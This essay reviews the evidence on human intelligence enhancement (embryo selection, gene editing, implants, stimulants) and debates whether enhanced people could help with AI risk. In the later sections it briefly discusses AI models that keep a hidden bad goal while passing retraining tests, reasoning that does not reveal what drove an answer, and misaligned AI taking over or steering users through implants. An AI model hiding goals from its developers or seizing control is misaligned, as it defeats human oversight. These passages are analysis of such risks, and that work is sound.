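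Nucleus also says its score captures about 62 percent of the influence of common genetic variants. If so, even a perfect score based on common variants would add only about 9 points with ten embryos. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis using data from 2016 and 2017, reached the same ceiling by a different calculation. To reach Shulman and Bostrom's 11.5 points, companies would also have to measure the effects of rare variants, which is harder because few people carry each one.

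Some critics accept gains of roughly this size. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* describes a simulation in which selecting among ten embryos added 6 IQ points and larger numbers added little more. The essay also reports that one person's score differs by 8 points on average between two IQ tests taken a month apart, so parents could never tell from a test whether selection had worked for their child. A gain from selection would still show up in the average across many children, because random testing errors cancel out.

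### Why real couples would gain less

A genetic score can predict IQ in the general population even when the variants it counts have no direct effect on a child's intelligence. Suppose a variant is more common in a richer ethnic group. Children in that group may do better on tests because of their schools, and the variant will appear to raise intelligence. Parents' genes can also influence the home they provide. None of this helps a couple choose between their own embryos, which would all grow up in the same home. If a correlation of 0.4 in the population falls to 0.3 between siblings, the gain from choosing among ten embryos falls from 6.5 IQ points to 4.9.

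Researchers can check for this by comparing adult siblings to see whether the one with the higher score has the higher IQ. Nucleus tested its score on about 40,000 siblings. They had taken only a short reasoning test, so the company adjusted the result upwards to allow for the test's errors. The adjustment is reasonable because parents care about ability rather than luck on one test, but it assumes that the short test measures the same ability as a full IQ test, only less precisely.

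Even an accurate average is a poor guide to the result for one family. On September 11, 2026, the National Advertising Division, an American industry watchdog, recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately identify which embryo would be the smartest. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reported that the watchdog also objected to the company's claims about disease, height and eye colour, and that Nucleus would appeal. Selection could still produce a real gain in intelligence even if the watchdog is right. With a correlation of 0.44 between score and IQ among siblings, the higher scorer of two would have the higher IQ only about 64 percent of the time.

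Karavani and colleagues found the same problem with height, which genetic scores predict better than they predict IQ. In 28 large families whose children had grown up, the child with the highest genetic score for height was usually not the tallest. For IQ, they calculated what would happen if average parents chose the highest-scoring of ten embryos, using a score that explained 15 percent of the variation. The child's expected IQ would be 106, with a 95 percent range of 88 to 125 and about a one in four chance of falling below the population average.

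Most couples also have fewer than ten embryos. A typical IVF cycle produces three to eight viable ones, with a median of five, and many of those never become babies. With five embryos and a score with a correlation of 0.4, the gain would be 4.9 points if the top embryo were certain to become a child. If each transfer has an even chance of failing and the couple tries the next-best embryo after each failure, the average gain for couples who have a child is 2.8 points. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* modelled such losses for two groups of real patients, using the best score from 2016. The gain of about 3 points from ten embryos shrank to 0.4 in one group and 0.7 in the other.

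Ancestry also affects how much embryo selection can deliver, because most of the genetic data come from people of European descent. Herasight's own figures show that a European family with five embryos could cut a child's risk of diabetes by 47 percent, compared with 29 percent for an African family. In the interview *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, Herasight's Jonathan Anomaly discusses why most clients do not simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. A couple who reject that embryo because of a high risk of schizophrenia give up some of the gain in IQ.

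In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, the main body for US fertility doctors, concluded that polygenic screening is unproven and that clinics should not yet use it. There is no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be, and Live Science (2026) notes that little compels companies to disclose the studies behind their services. Evidence from siblings makes a gain of a few points likely, but nobody has measured the gain in selected children, and the first ones are still too young for a useful test.

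Gaining a few IQ points per child would have little effect on a whole country, but it would have a larger effect on the number of people with very high IQs. About 2.5 percent of American babies, or some 90,000 a year, are conceived through IVF. If their parents resembled everyone else, about 120 of these babies would grow up to have an IQ of 145 or more. Raising the group's average by five points would increase that to about 345. Nearly 5,000 babies born in the country each year already reach that level, so embryo selection would increase the total by less than 5 percent.

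### Many generations in a laboratory

Shulman and Bostrom thought much larger gains could come from what they called iterated embryo selection. A laboratory would choose the best embryos, grow their stem cells into eggs and sperm, cross these to make new embryos, and repeat the process. They assumed that new eggs and sperm could mature in six months or less, whereas a human generation takes 25 years or more. Only the last generation of embryos would become children.

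If each round added 6.5 points, sixteen rounds would add about 104 points in eight years, raising the average to roughly the IQ of 205 that Benson-Tilsen wants. But the gain per round would shrink, because each round uses up some of the genetic differences that selection relies on. Crossing close relatives also brings harmful recessive genes together. A laboratory could start with many donors to avoid both problems, but then the children would be less closely related to any one couple. With eight equal donors, a child would get about an eighth of its DNA from each, whereas a child ordinarily gets half from each parent.

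The main missing step is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells, as the reference entry *Iterated embryo selection* also notes. Japanese researchers made mouse eggs from stem cells in 2016 and obtained healthy pups, but fewer than one in twenty of the embryos survived to birth. By 2025, researchers had grown only immature forerunners of eggs and sperm from human stem cells. That year, a team in Oregon tried a different method, putting the nuclei of skin cells into donated human eggs. About 9 percent of the fertilised eggs reached the stage at which clinics can transfer embryos, but their chromosomes were abnormal.

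| Step | In animals | In people |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing embryos by polygenic score | Cattle breeders do this commercially | Clinics do this |
| Making eggs and sperm from stem cells | Healthy mice | Immature forerunners only, by 2025 |
| Repeating selection over several laboratory generations | No published success | Not possible yet |
| Editing one gene in an embryo | Routine in mice | Three children in China, born in 2018 and 2019 |
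| Editing dozens of sites | Pigs, by editing cells and then cloning them | Only cells in a dish |

Even without repeated rounds, laboratory-made eggs could give a couple 100 embryos instead of five, which would raise the gain from 4.9 to 10.6 points if the correlation were 0.4. Losses would also matter little, because the second-best and third-best of 100 embryos are almost as good as the best.

### Editing at many sites

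Gene editing could add variants that no parent or donor has. But intelligence depends on thousands of variants, each with a very small effect, so a large gain would need many edits.

In a simplified model, raising a person's IQ by 15 points would take about 100 correct genetic edits. The model assumes that 10,000 variants affect IQ, that all have the same effect, and that each of a person's two copies has an even chance of being the better version. The average person then has 10,000 better copies out of 20,000, with a standard deviation across people of about 71. If genes account for half of the variation in IQ, one standard deviation of these copies is worth 10.6 points, or about 0.15 points per copy. Some real variants have larger effects, so an editor who started with those would need fewer edits.

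However, nobody knows which edits to make. Neighbouring variants tend to pass from parent to child together, so a score can predict a trait well by measuring a variant that has no effect on it but sits next to one that does. Embryo selection still works, because an embryo that inherits one variant usually inherits the other. But editing only the variant that has no effect would not change the trait.

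The editing would also have to be very safe. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited a single gene in the embryos of twins born in 2018, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Neither twin got the exact mutation he intended. In 2020, researchers in New York found that cutting DNA at one place could make a human embryo lose a whole chromosome. Newer editors that don't cut both strands of DNA reduce this danger, but the risk of an error would still add up over a hundred edits.

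The American company eGenesis has made pigs with 69 genetic edits so that people can receive their kidneys, and surgeons in Boston transplanted one of the kidneys into a patient in March 2024. This is limited evidence that similar editing could raise human intelligence. Fifty-nine of the edits disabled copies of the same virus, so one set of molecular scissors could cut them all, whereas a hundred edits for intelligence would each need a different target. The company also edited cells in a dish, chose the ones that came out right and cloned pigs from them. Doing the same for a child would mean cloning a human, which many countries ban.

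### Beyond anyone alive

The simplified model also shows why nobody should take the largest predictions literally. A person with all 20,000 better copies would be 141 standard deviations above the average, or about 1,500 IQ points. The model adds up the effects of variants as if they never interacted, which has worked fairly well for the people studied. Almost all of them were within three or four standard deviations of the average, so the studies can't show whether the effects still add up far beyond that range. For example, two variants that each speed up brain cell growth might be harmful in combination even if each is helpful alone.

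Breeding of farm animals suggests that selection can push a trait far beyond its original range. Chickens bred for meat in 2005 grew to more than four times the weight of a 1957 breed on the same feed. Breeders in the 1950s had never seen such a bird, so the heaviest chicken then alive was not near the limit of what selection could produce. But fast-growing chickens often have weak legs and failing hearts, and breeders took decades to discover and reduce these problems. They could also discard the birds that turned out badly, which would not be possible with children.

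*Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* answers the worry about side effects by noting that selection only picks from natural variation. Genes associated with higher IQ slightly raise the risk of anorexia, for example, but few parents would be dismayed to learn that a child conceived without selection was clever. This argument works well when a couple chooses among five embryos, any of which they might have had anyway. It does not cover ten rounds of selection or hundreds of edits, which would produce combinations of genes that no human has ever had.

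### What brain implants do

A brain implant could, in principle, help people who are already adults. Existing implants help patients. Cochlear implants, which stimulate the nerve that carries sound to the brain, let more than a million people hear. Deep brain stimulation reduces tremor in many people with Parkinson's disease. Newer brain-computer interfaces let some paralysed people type, move a cursor or talk through a computer.

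In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, described a man with the nerve disease ALS whose speech strangers could no longer understand. The team put 256 electrodes into the brain area that controls the muscles for speech. When he tried to talk, software matched the signals to words from a vocabulary of 125,000 and identified about 97 percent of his words correctly. He communicated at about 32 words a minute, compared with around 160 in ordinary conversation. Two other Californian teams had reached 62 and 78 words a minute in 2023, but with many more errors.

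In 2024, Elon Musk's company Neuralink put its first human implant, with 1,024 electrodes, into a man paralysed below the shoulders. He soon used it to play chess on a laptop. The implant let him control the cursor but did not help him choose his moves.

For a healthy person, a faster link has the weakness Yudkowsky saw in Engelbart's tools, because it speeds up only the mechanical part of the work. Suppose a lawyer spends ten hours writing a 3,000-word argument. At 50 words a minute, the typing takes one hour. If an implant could transfer the words instantly, she would finish in nine hours, which makes her about 11 percent more productive. Faster input wouldn't help much either. Her eyes already send her brain millions of bits a second, yet she reads only a few words a second because she has to understand them.

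A person with a brain implant could use it to consult an AI model, but the model would do the extra reasoning, and she can already consult one with a keyboard. To improve her own reasoning, the implant would have to change how her brain processes ideas, and, as Benson-Tilsen pointed out, nobody knows what program it should run.

The closest thing to an exception is a 2018 experiment on memory. Researchers at Wake Forest in North Carolina worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a part of the brain that forms memories. They recorded the patterns of activity that accompanied correct answers on a memory test, then used these patterns to stimulate the same cells during later tests. The patients' scores rose by about 35 percent. The stimulation improved a mental function directly, which a faster connection to a computer does not do. But the group was small and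 many of the patients had memory problems to begin with, so the experiment doesn't show what stimulation would do for a healthy memory, let alone for reasoning.

### What drugs do

Drugs work within hours, but their measured effects are small. In 2020 Roberts and colleagues pooled trials of three stimulants in healthy adults. Modafinil improved performance on mental tests by 0.12 standard deviations and methylphenidate (Ritalin) by 0.21, while amphetamine had no clear effect. The two gains equal about two and three points on an IQ-like scale, and they last only as long as the drug does.

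A 2023 experiment by Bowman and colleagues suggests that better scores on simple tests may not carry over to harder problems. Forty people had to choose the most valuable set of objects that would fit within a weight limit, which becomes very hard as the number of objects grows. On stimulants they tried harder and spent longer, but the quality of their choices fell. The result shows how a drug could increase effort without improving thought, though a sample of forty is too small to be conclusive.

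### How long each method would take

Drugs are available now, but they do little. Nobody has a basis for estimating when an implant that improves reasoning might arrive. Every genetic method requires waiting about 20 years for a child to grow up, and usually several more for them to finish training as a scientist.

The table below adds that delay to the time each method still needs. For laboratory-made eggs, it uses an older forecast from the prediction site Metaculus, quoted in *Iterated embryo selection*, which put the first birth from such an egg in the mid-2030s. The last two rows depend on assumptions, and the real dates could easily be decades later.

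| Method | Development still needed | First selected or edited people turn 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection among five to ten embryos | None | About 2046 |
| Selection among 100 embryos | Human eggs from stem cells, perhaps by 2035 | About 2055 |
| Ten rounds of selection | Both eggs and sperm by 2035, then five years of rounds | About 2061 |
| Editing at 100 sites | Safe editing and known targets, if both are ready by 2040 | About 2061 |

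These dates leave out most of the safety testing. A careful researcher would want to see healthy monkeys born from laboratory-made eggs before trying the method on people, and monkeys take several years to mature. Problems that appear only in middle age would take much longer to find.

AI could speed up the laboratory work, since it has already found new results in mathematics and could do the same in biology. But even if every missing technique had been ready in December 2026, the first edited children would not turn 20 until 2047, and ten rounds of selection would add five years.

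## The case for smarter people before superintelligent machines, 2023 to 2026

Genetic methods can't win a race against AI because they will start to produce results in the 2040s at the earliest, and their best-known supporters don't expect them to win. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to stop the race first. In 2008 Yudkowsky warned that waiting for smarter people before working on safe AI could be fatal. By 2023 he thought that researchers were nowhere near making a superintelligent machine safe, and that enhancing people was one of the few ways to escape the danger.

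### A halt first, then smarter people

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a web page for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that alignment looks solvable in principle, but that people can't yet tell a real solution from one that only seems right. They compare AI researchers to alchemists, who kept mistaking a false sense of enlightenment for knowledge of how to turn lead into gold. Real knowledge of how to do it, using nuclear physics, ought to feel different. The world survived the alchemists' mistakes, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect a similar mistake with superintelligence to kill everyone.

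An invented example shows why this kind of judgement matters. Suppose researchers produce 100 plans for aligning a superintelligence, and two of them would work. Reviewers approve 90 percent of the good plans and 20 percent of the bad ones, or about 1.8 good plans and 19.6 bad ones, so an approved plan has only an 8 percent chance of working. If smarter reviewers still approved 90 percent of the good plans but only one in 200 of the bad ones, that chance would rise to 79 percent, even though the plans were the same. Ashby similarly argued in 1956 that ideas are easy to produce and hard to select.

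Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or John von Neumann could be this selective. Such people might notice when they were rationalising and stop expecting flawed ideas to work. Their example is Einstein, who found general relativity mostly by thinking hard about a few clues. But he spent much of his last thirty years on a unified theory of physics that never worked. Even he couldn't always tell when he was on the right track, and nobody can yet test whether someone smarter would do better.

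Many AI researchers hope instead that AI will solve alignment for them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve a problem that the best researchers cannot would already be dangerous. Its makers would also have no correct answers to train it on and no way to check its proposal. AI's success in mathematics is only partly reassuring, because people and software can check a proof, but nobody has managed to state "this machine is safe" in a form that could be proved. AI could still help with the parts of alignment work that people can check, such as finding flaws in a plan.

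The authors are sure that AI companies must stop, but they find it "very uncertain" whether enhancement would work. They still call it the most promising of several paths that humanity should explore. Their optimism about the biology comes from talking to biotech researchers. They invite people who dislike enhancement to support the halt anyway. They also say that enhancement is not a plan for surviving a breakthrough in 2028 or 2032, since the enhanced researchers would need years or decades to work. Producing people smarter than von Neumann would probably take repeated embryo selection or gene editing at many sites, so the halt would have to last into the 2060s.

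They don't expect modestly smarter people to have alien motives, because their brains would work much like everyone else's, but they worry that a brilliant group might seize power. As safeguards, they suggest starting with visibly altruistic people, raising their intelligence slowly and having them work in a well-designed institution. However, nobody can check whether an embryo is altruistic, and the methods that might produce such large gains all work on embryos.

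### Are good outcomes harder to reach than bad ones?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen gives a fuller argument in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). HIA stands for human intelligence amplification and X-risk for existential risk, here the risk that AI ends humanity. He uses AGI to mean a machine with enough general intelligence to improve itself and take over the world. One of his reasons is that Yudkowsky, whom he considers the best thinker on the subject, recommends enhancement. This adds no independent evidence, so his case depends on his other reasons.

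The most important argument is that there are fewer ways to reach a good outcome than a bad one. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but surgery requires knowing where to cut and what to do afterwards. Similarly, making nuclear material melt down is easier than getting steady heat from it. Because good outcomes take more ideas, Benson-Tilsen expects extra intelligence to help bring them about more than it helps cause bad ones.

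Suppose dangerous AI requires three hard ideas and safe AI requires ten, and researchers have the same chance of finding each one:

| | Each idea has a 50% chance | Each idea has an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI (3 ideas) | 12.5% | 51% |
| Safe AI (10 ideas) | 0.1% | 11% |

Smarter researchers make safe AI about 110 times as likely and dangerous AI only four times as likely, as Benson-Tilsen's argument predicts. But the chance of dangerous AI rises by 39 percentage points and the chance of safe AI by 11. The percentage-point increase matters more if companies may build whatever they can work out, because somebody will probably build the dangerous version first. If a halt prevents companies from building it, researchers can keep looking for the other seven ideas. The argument therefore supports enhancing people during a halt much better than it supports enhancing them without one.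 Wei Dai's 2011 argument that the risk rises before it falls had a similar weakness.

Benson-Tilsen also argues that a careful AGI developer needs more foresight than a careless one, because safety has to work the first time. A failed attempt to build AGI leaves everyone alive, so a careless developer can try again. The strength of this argument depends on how much developers can learn from weaker systems. They already find and correct many faults in today's models, which is useful practice if stronger models go wrong in similar ways. Benson-Tilsen, however, thinks most of the important problems will appear only in AGI itself.

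His third reason is that abundance would weaken the motive to build AGI. Its supporters promise cures, cheap energy and longer lives. If millions of brilliant people were already providing these, fewer people would accept the risk of AGI, and companies would find it harder to defend. Benson-Tilsen repeated the argument in March 2026 in *New cause area*, a post on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. One commenter replied that a shortage of clever people is not why anyone is building AGI. Companies expect machines to be cheaper, easier to control and available much sooner. The commenter has the better argument, because an investor who hopes for AGI in a few years has little reason to wait for a generation of children. Benson-Tilsen has since written that the effect is presumably not very large.

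He also hopes that smarter AI developers would see the danger, much as someone who understands exponential growth takes a pandemic seriously at the first thousand cases. Developers can now dismiss their critics as people who don't understand the technology. That would be harder if the critics were obviously smarter and knew more about AI.

### Benson-Tilsen's case against his own plan

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen looks for ways enhancement could make matters worse. He doesn't believe all of them, but some worry him. He assumes that anyone could use the technology, because limiting it to good people would be unfair and impractical.

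He divides AI research into "Red" work, which scales up proven methods in huge training runs, and "Blue" work, which looks for new ideas. Enhancement would speed up Blue work most, since it depends on hard thinking. But Blue work is also harder to regulate, and a halt is most likely to miss it. A government can find a data centre by its chips and electricity use, while someone with a new idea may need only an ordinary computer.

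Regulation might not speed up to match. Campaigners have to explain the danger, politicians have to negotiate, and everyone needs time to change their minds. Most of these people would be adults born too early to benefit from genetic enhancement.

Alignment research may also make poor use of extra talent. AI researchers get quick feedback and can work in parallel, and a new training method often works with many existing systems. Alignment researchers first have to understand why earlier approaches can't work, so newcomers often duplicate each other's efforts. Benson-Tilsen concludes that a large number of fairly smart people would mostly help AI advance, while alignment needs extremely smart ones. This is a problem for his plan because embryo selection, the only genetic method now for sale, adds just a few IQ points.

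Enhanced people might also be more capable without being wiser. Benson-Tilsen compares them to a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength, and who would do a great deal of harm unless the child also had an adult's self-control. He adds that the first parents to use a controversial technology might be unusually willing to break rules, and might pass this on to their children.

One commenter, assuming their own IQ was 145, estimated that about 11 million people were smarter and that almost none of them worked on the dangers of AI. The commenter concluded that intelligence has surprisingly little to do with "strategic competence", the ability to see which problems matter most and act on them. Benson-Tilsen called this probably his most important uncertainty. The estimate is only rough evidence, because people may see a danger and still choose work that pays better or interests them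 more, and some may have judged the danger to be small. But enhanced people would face the same temptations, so the objection doesn't depend on whether clever people misunderstand the risk or ignore it.

### Would enhanced people be harder to align than AI?

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in November 2025 that enhancing people would make the alignment problem worse. He imagines laboratories that make eggs and sperm from stem cells, edit and select the embryos, and grow them in artificial wombs. At $100,000 per child, roughly the present cost of IVF with a surrogate mother, a trillion dollars a year would pay for ten million children, about as many as are born in China annually. Society would soon depend on the enhanced people's decisions, so they would need good values as much as an AI would. People are already known to be selfish, to scheme and to behave worse when they gain power.

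On the forum LessWrong, a user called kh replied with *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*. The reply lists advantages of the human route but does not weigh them against those of AI, though kh accepts that AI has some too. It directly addresses only some of Millidge's points.

Millidge notes that engineers know which algorithm, data and rewards they used to train an AI, while nobody has comparable knowledge of the brain. To find genes for good character, scientists would have to rely on correlations among people who already exist, because an experiment would mean creating children and waiting twenty years. Yet developers who know how they trained a model still don't know what values it ended up with. kh points out that people have long experience of raising children, and that voters and politicians could imagine millions of Einsteins better than millions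 of AIs. Experience of raising children is useful for people near the present human range of intelligence, but much less so for anyone with the IQ of 300 that Millidge considers possible.

His argument about inspection is stronger. Developers can read an AI's written reasoning and measure its internal activity without its noticing, whereas a person always notices a brain scanner, and no scanner can detect a plot. An AI's written reasoning doesn't always show what determined its answer, but it reveals more than anyone can learn from inspecting a human brain. Societies instead restrain people by watching what they do, which works partly because no individual is far more capable than everyone else.

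Developers also control what an AI learns from. Children, by contrast, look for information on their own, and if they suspect propaganda, they often conclude the opposite of what a teacher tells them. Millidge admits that developers can't easily check everything in the vast collections of text they use for early training, though they design more of the later training themselves.

The two routes also differ in how people can control development over time. A developer can pause an AI, return to an earlier version, or put copies through different training. A developer who finds a bad goal can retrain the model until the goal seems to be gone, though Millidge concedes that the model may only have learned to pass the test while keeping the goal. A pause also helps only if the developer notices the problem and is willing to stop. Nobody can pause a child's development, but it takes twenty years,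 and Millidge accepts that the birth of the first enhanced children would give society 10 to 20 years' warning. kh adds that people could think longer about each step, and that governments could pass laws roughly as fast as events unfolded.

Developers can also change an AI's internal connections directly, while the nearest equivalent in a brain would be crude artificial rewards and punishments. Millidge thinks this creates a dilemma, because neuroscientists who could read and edit brains as precisely as engineers can edit AIs would also know enough to upload a brain or build AI on the same principles. In 2008, Yudkowsky used a similar argument against upgrading brains. This is a good objection to enhancement methods that rely on such control, but parents can select embryos without it.

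Copying makes AI easier to align, because developers have to align only one AI and can then copy it perfectly, while every enhanced child would be different. But it also has a serious drawback. Suppose a company needs 10,000 scientists, and each enhanced person has a 1 percent chance of being a psychopath. About 100 of them will be, and the other 9,900 can restrain them. If the company instead trains one AI with a 1 percent chance of equally bad values and copies it 10,000 times, there is a 99 percent chance that none of the copies is bad and a 1 percent chance that all of them are. The expected number of bad scientists is 100 in both cases, but only the AI can produce 10,000 of them with nobody to oppose them. A commenter on kh's post defended enhancement for this reason. Enhancement would offer less protection if laboratories used the same few donors or the same faulty genetic score for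 everyone.

Millidge asks what society should do if a tenth of a group of enhanced people turn out to be brilliant sociopaths plotting to take over. Most people accept that a company may shut down or retrain a bad AI model, but imprisoning even a few people for a trait their makers gave them would be far harder to defend. The commenter thought a tenth was a bit high and expected it only if the genetic data were unreliable.

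These points reflect a disagreement about where human values come from. Millidge thinks culture transmits the values people most want to preserve, largely through language, so an AI trained on human writing can learn them. As evidence, he cites language models' strong grasp of present-day morality. kh expects minds built like ours, and raised in societies like ours, to end up with similar values, and considers it reckless to hand the future to a new kind of mind. Psychopaths complicate both views. They grow up with the same language and culture as other people and can often explain moral rules well, so learning about morality isn't enough to make someone care about it. They also have human brains, so kh can't assume that every small change to a human mind is harmless.

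kh's other arguments concern people who are never enhanced. Brilliant humans would still need food, air and sleep, so they would have little reason to make the planet unlivable for others. They would also be expensive to raise, which would leave paid work for people with an IQ of 100. They would grow up in different families and countries, so no single laboratory would control them. Brain size and the existing supply of helpful genes would limit how far they could go, at least at first.

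Part of the dispute arises because the writers have different numbers of people in mind. Yudkowsky and Soares want a group of researchers somewhat beyond today's best, working under supervision during a halt. Millidge describes a new population that takes over the economy. His objections are much stronger against creating that population than against enhancing a small group of researchers, while kh's claim that enhanced humans would remain similar to us is much stronger for the small group.

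### Forty years against ten

Millidge allows 15 to 30 years to develop the technology for mass use, at least 20 more for the children to grow up, and a few more before they solve problems. His total is 40 to 50 years even at full speed, and he considers ten years a long timeline for AGI. Benson-Tilsen is more hopeful about the first stage, guessing that $200 million to $1 billion could produce the basic technique in five or ten years, but the children would still have to grow up.

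In *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026), Benson-Tilsen concedes that genetic enhancement is almost useless if AGI comes within 15 years, but he doesn't think anyone should be so sure that it will. He argues that AI models got most of their abilities by copying what people had written, and that they remain poor at creating new concepts. That claim was already disputed in August 2026, and two months later Claude's 3SUM algorithm succeeded where expert theorists had failed. Another of his reasons, that models need far more examples than people do to learn something, still holds, but the evidence has shifted against long forecasts.

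His stronger reply, which he had also made in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, is that some work should pay off if AGI takes longer than expected. He imagines that enhanced people could save the world in 40 years instead of 50. The benefit is the chance that AGI would otherwise arrive in those ten years. If AGI has the same chance p of arriving each year, this is (1 − p)<sup>40</sup> − (1 − p)<sup>50</sup>. Benson-Tilsen works out the cases of 5 and 10 percent, and the same formula gives the other two:

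| Chance of AGI each year | Chance of no AGI by year 40 | Chance of no AGI by year 50 | Benefit of being ready ten years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67% | 61% | 6.4 points |
| 5% | 13% | 8% | 5.2 points |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0 point |
| 20% | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.01 point |

Lowering the chance of human extinction by one percentage point is a very large benefit. But the calculation assumes that unaligned AGI kills everyone and that enhanced people will certainly prevent this once they are ready. If they had a one in five chance of succeeding, every benefit would be a fifth as large. Anyone who thinks AGI has a 20 percent chance of arriving each year has almost no reason to fund enhancement, unless something lowers that chance.

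If a treaty to halt AI development cut the yearly chance of AGI from 20 percent to 1 percent, enhancement would go from nearly worthless to the most valuable option in the table. Benson-Tilsen also argues that a halt needs enhancement, asking, "We pause, and then what?" He expects governments to control large training runs more easily than new ideas, so the chance of AGI would never fall to zero. Even at 1 percent a year, the chance of AGI within 40 years would be one in three. He compares a halt to bailing out a leaking boat, because someone has to use the time gained to mend the hull.

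This answers the objection about time only if a halt happens, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares put the halt first. It also doesn't show that enhancement is the best use of the time, since ordinary researchers could work on alignment throughout the halt and governments could improve the treaty. Benson-Tilsen replies that hardly anyone works on enhancement, so one more person would make more difference there than in AI safety.

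Several critics would prefer to enhance adults, who can consent and wouldn't need twenty years to grow up. Benson-Tilsen agrees that this would be better if anyone knew how to do it. But the adult brain is hard to reach with surgery or drugs, and each experiment could take months or years. Geneticists have data from large numbers of living people, while a new treatment for adults would begin with one volunteer. He says he would probably join an adult project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without one, he expects adult methods to take decades too.

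### Eugenics and inequality

Eugenics was a movement to improve the human population by controlling who had children. In the twentieth century, American states forcibly sterilised more than 60,000 people, and Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000. When Benson-Tilsen proposed enhancement on the Effective Altruism Forum, one critic replied that the forum had already had this argument many times. The critic thought that repeating it damaged effective altruism's work in poorer countries and drove away members of groups that eugenicists had persecuted, however carefully people phrased their arguments.

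Benson-Tilsen answered that he opposes eugenics because it lets a state or an elite decide which traits are good, whereas he wants parents to choose. He rejects paying particular kinds of people to have children or not to have them, and says he is interested in differences between individuals, not between ancestry groups. He avoids the word "enhancement" because it suggests a single standard of what is better. His position does differ from the old eugenics programmes, but he accepted that newcomers might not see this. His reply therefore answers the moral charge better than it answers the worry about the movement's reputation.

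Another critic believed Benson-Tilsen meant well but thought this didn't matter, because an inventor has little say in how others use a technology. The critic expected that if Bulgarians embraced genetic enhancement and Romanians banned it, they would treat Romanians as inferior. Benson-Tilsen replied that there would be no clear line between the groups, because parents would choose different methods for different reasons, and chance and upbringing would still affect every child.

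Whether he is right depends on the size of the gain. If enhancement adds 6.5 IQ points, a randomly chosen enhanced child would score higher than a randomly chosen unenhanced one about 62 percent of the time, so nobody could reliably tell the groups apart. But Benson-Tilsen wants to let parents have children whose IQs would be expected to average about 175. With the usual standard deviation of 15 points in both groups, the enhanced child would then score higher more than 99.9 percent of the time. Children with intermediate gains might fill the gap between the groups, but only if the methods that produce such gains were widely used. People have also discriminated over much smaller differences.

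Benson-Tilsen considers it fairly plausible that an authoritarian government would force people to use the technology, and one of his worst cases is a state that selects children for obedience. He thinks the worst abuses are unlikely, and he doesn't expect the most likely ones to be terrible. He cites mixed evidence from China, which has forced sterilisation on Uyghurs despite foreign protests but punished the unauthorised editing of embryos after an international outcry. He wants a liberal democracy to develop the technology first and set an example, though a government that wants obedient citizens could ignore it.

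Cost is the most practical objection. A critic predicted that a few rich families would buy advantages for children who already had plenty, and that those children might use their advantages for any purpose. Benson-Tilsen guesses that even powerful genetic enhancement could eventually cost $5,000 to $25,000 per embryo, and suggests public vouchers that let parents choose the genes. At that price, covering all 3.6 million babies born in the United States each year would cost $18 billion to $90 billion. A rich country could afford this, but many poorer ones couldn't. Even with equal funding, families of non-European descent would benefit less until researchers collected better genetic data for them.

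Removing lead from paint and other products is a cheaper way to raise intelligence. One commenter claimed that a charity doing this work raises IQ for less than a dollar per point. Nucleus charges $5,999 for a service that might add five points with five embryos, or about $1,200 per point before the cost of IVF. Benson-Tilsen said the lead work was fantastic if the figure was right, but that humanity also needs more exceptionally smart people, and that the gains from removing lead can't be repeated. For anyone concerned mainly with fairness or average intelligence, removing lead is the better investment.

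### Keeping up, merging, or letting AI go first

All these plans treat enhanced people as a way to control or avoid superintelligent machines, but Michael Florea, who runs a company that automates biological research, wants people to surpass them. In *Plan A*, a talk for the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, he argued that alignment, regulation and every other proposal for safe AGI would buy a few decades at best, and that to survive indefinitely, people must always be smarter than machines. He calls the pace of enhancement this requires "Intelligence Dominance Velocity" and suggests that a combination of methods could increase human cognitive abilities about a thousandfold.

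No existing scale can measure a thousandfold increase in intelligence. If there were one, machines that doubled their score every year would achieve that increase in ten years, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. If people improved only once every twenty-year generation, each generation would have to be about a million times as capable as the last to keep pace. Faster methods for adults would help, but machines can also improve by adding hardware, while the skull limits the size of the brain. Florea's worry that a one-time solution may not last is reasonable, but a permanent race against machines seems an even less reliable way to stay safe.

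Elon Musk would rather merge people with AI. He has argued since the 2010s that even friendly AI would leave people behind, and when presenting Neuralink's plans in 2019 he said that a fast enough brain implant would prevent this. He often describes AI as a third layer of the mind. In his account, the cortex is much more intelligent than the older parts of the brain that produce hunger and desire, yet it mostly serves them, and a digital layer might serve the cortex in the same way.

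The comparison leaves out that the cortex works with the older parts of the brain because it evolved with them and dies without them. An AI can keep running in a data centre after its user disconnects. A faster connection gives the AI no new reason to serve the person, and it might give a badly aligned AI more influence over what the person thinks and wants. *Biological superintelligence*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes human-like minds as a solution to AI safety and counts people with implants among them. Including them is convincing only if their own brains do most of the thinking. If a connected AI does most of it, someone still has to align that AI, and Florea accordingly lists merging among the fragile solutions.

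A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's post preferred the opposite order, in which researchers would first make AI safe and then use it to develop enhancement much faster and more safely than people could alone. The commenter feared that enhanced humans would remain tribal and biased, and suggested combining gains in intelligence with treatments that increase compassion. But the commenter also saw a great advantage in keeping people in charge, because if an AI without consciousness replaced humanity, nobody would be left to experience anything.

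This plan fits the likely timetable better than any other, because AI may soon speed up biology too. Benson-Tilsen objects to the first step. After about a decade of alignment research, he concluded that the problem is extremely difficult, that researchers aren't on course to solve it in time, and that more funding hardly helps. He would rather see additional money go toward a ban on AGI research or toward enhancement. If he is right about alignment, putting AI first means relying on a machine that nobody can trust, but putting enhancement first could delay cures and other benefits for decades if he is wrong.

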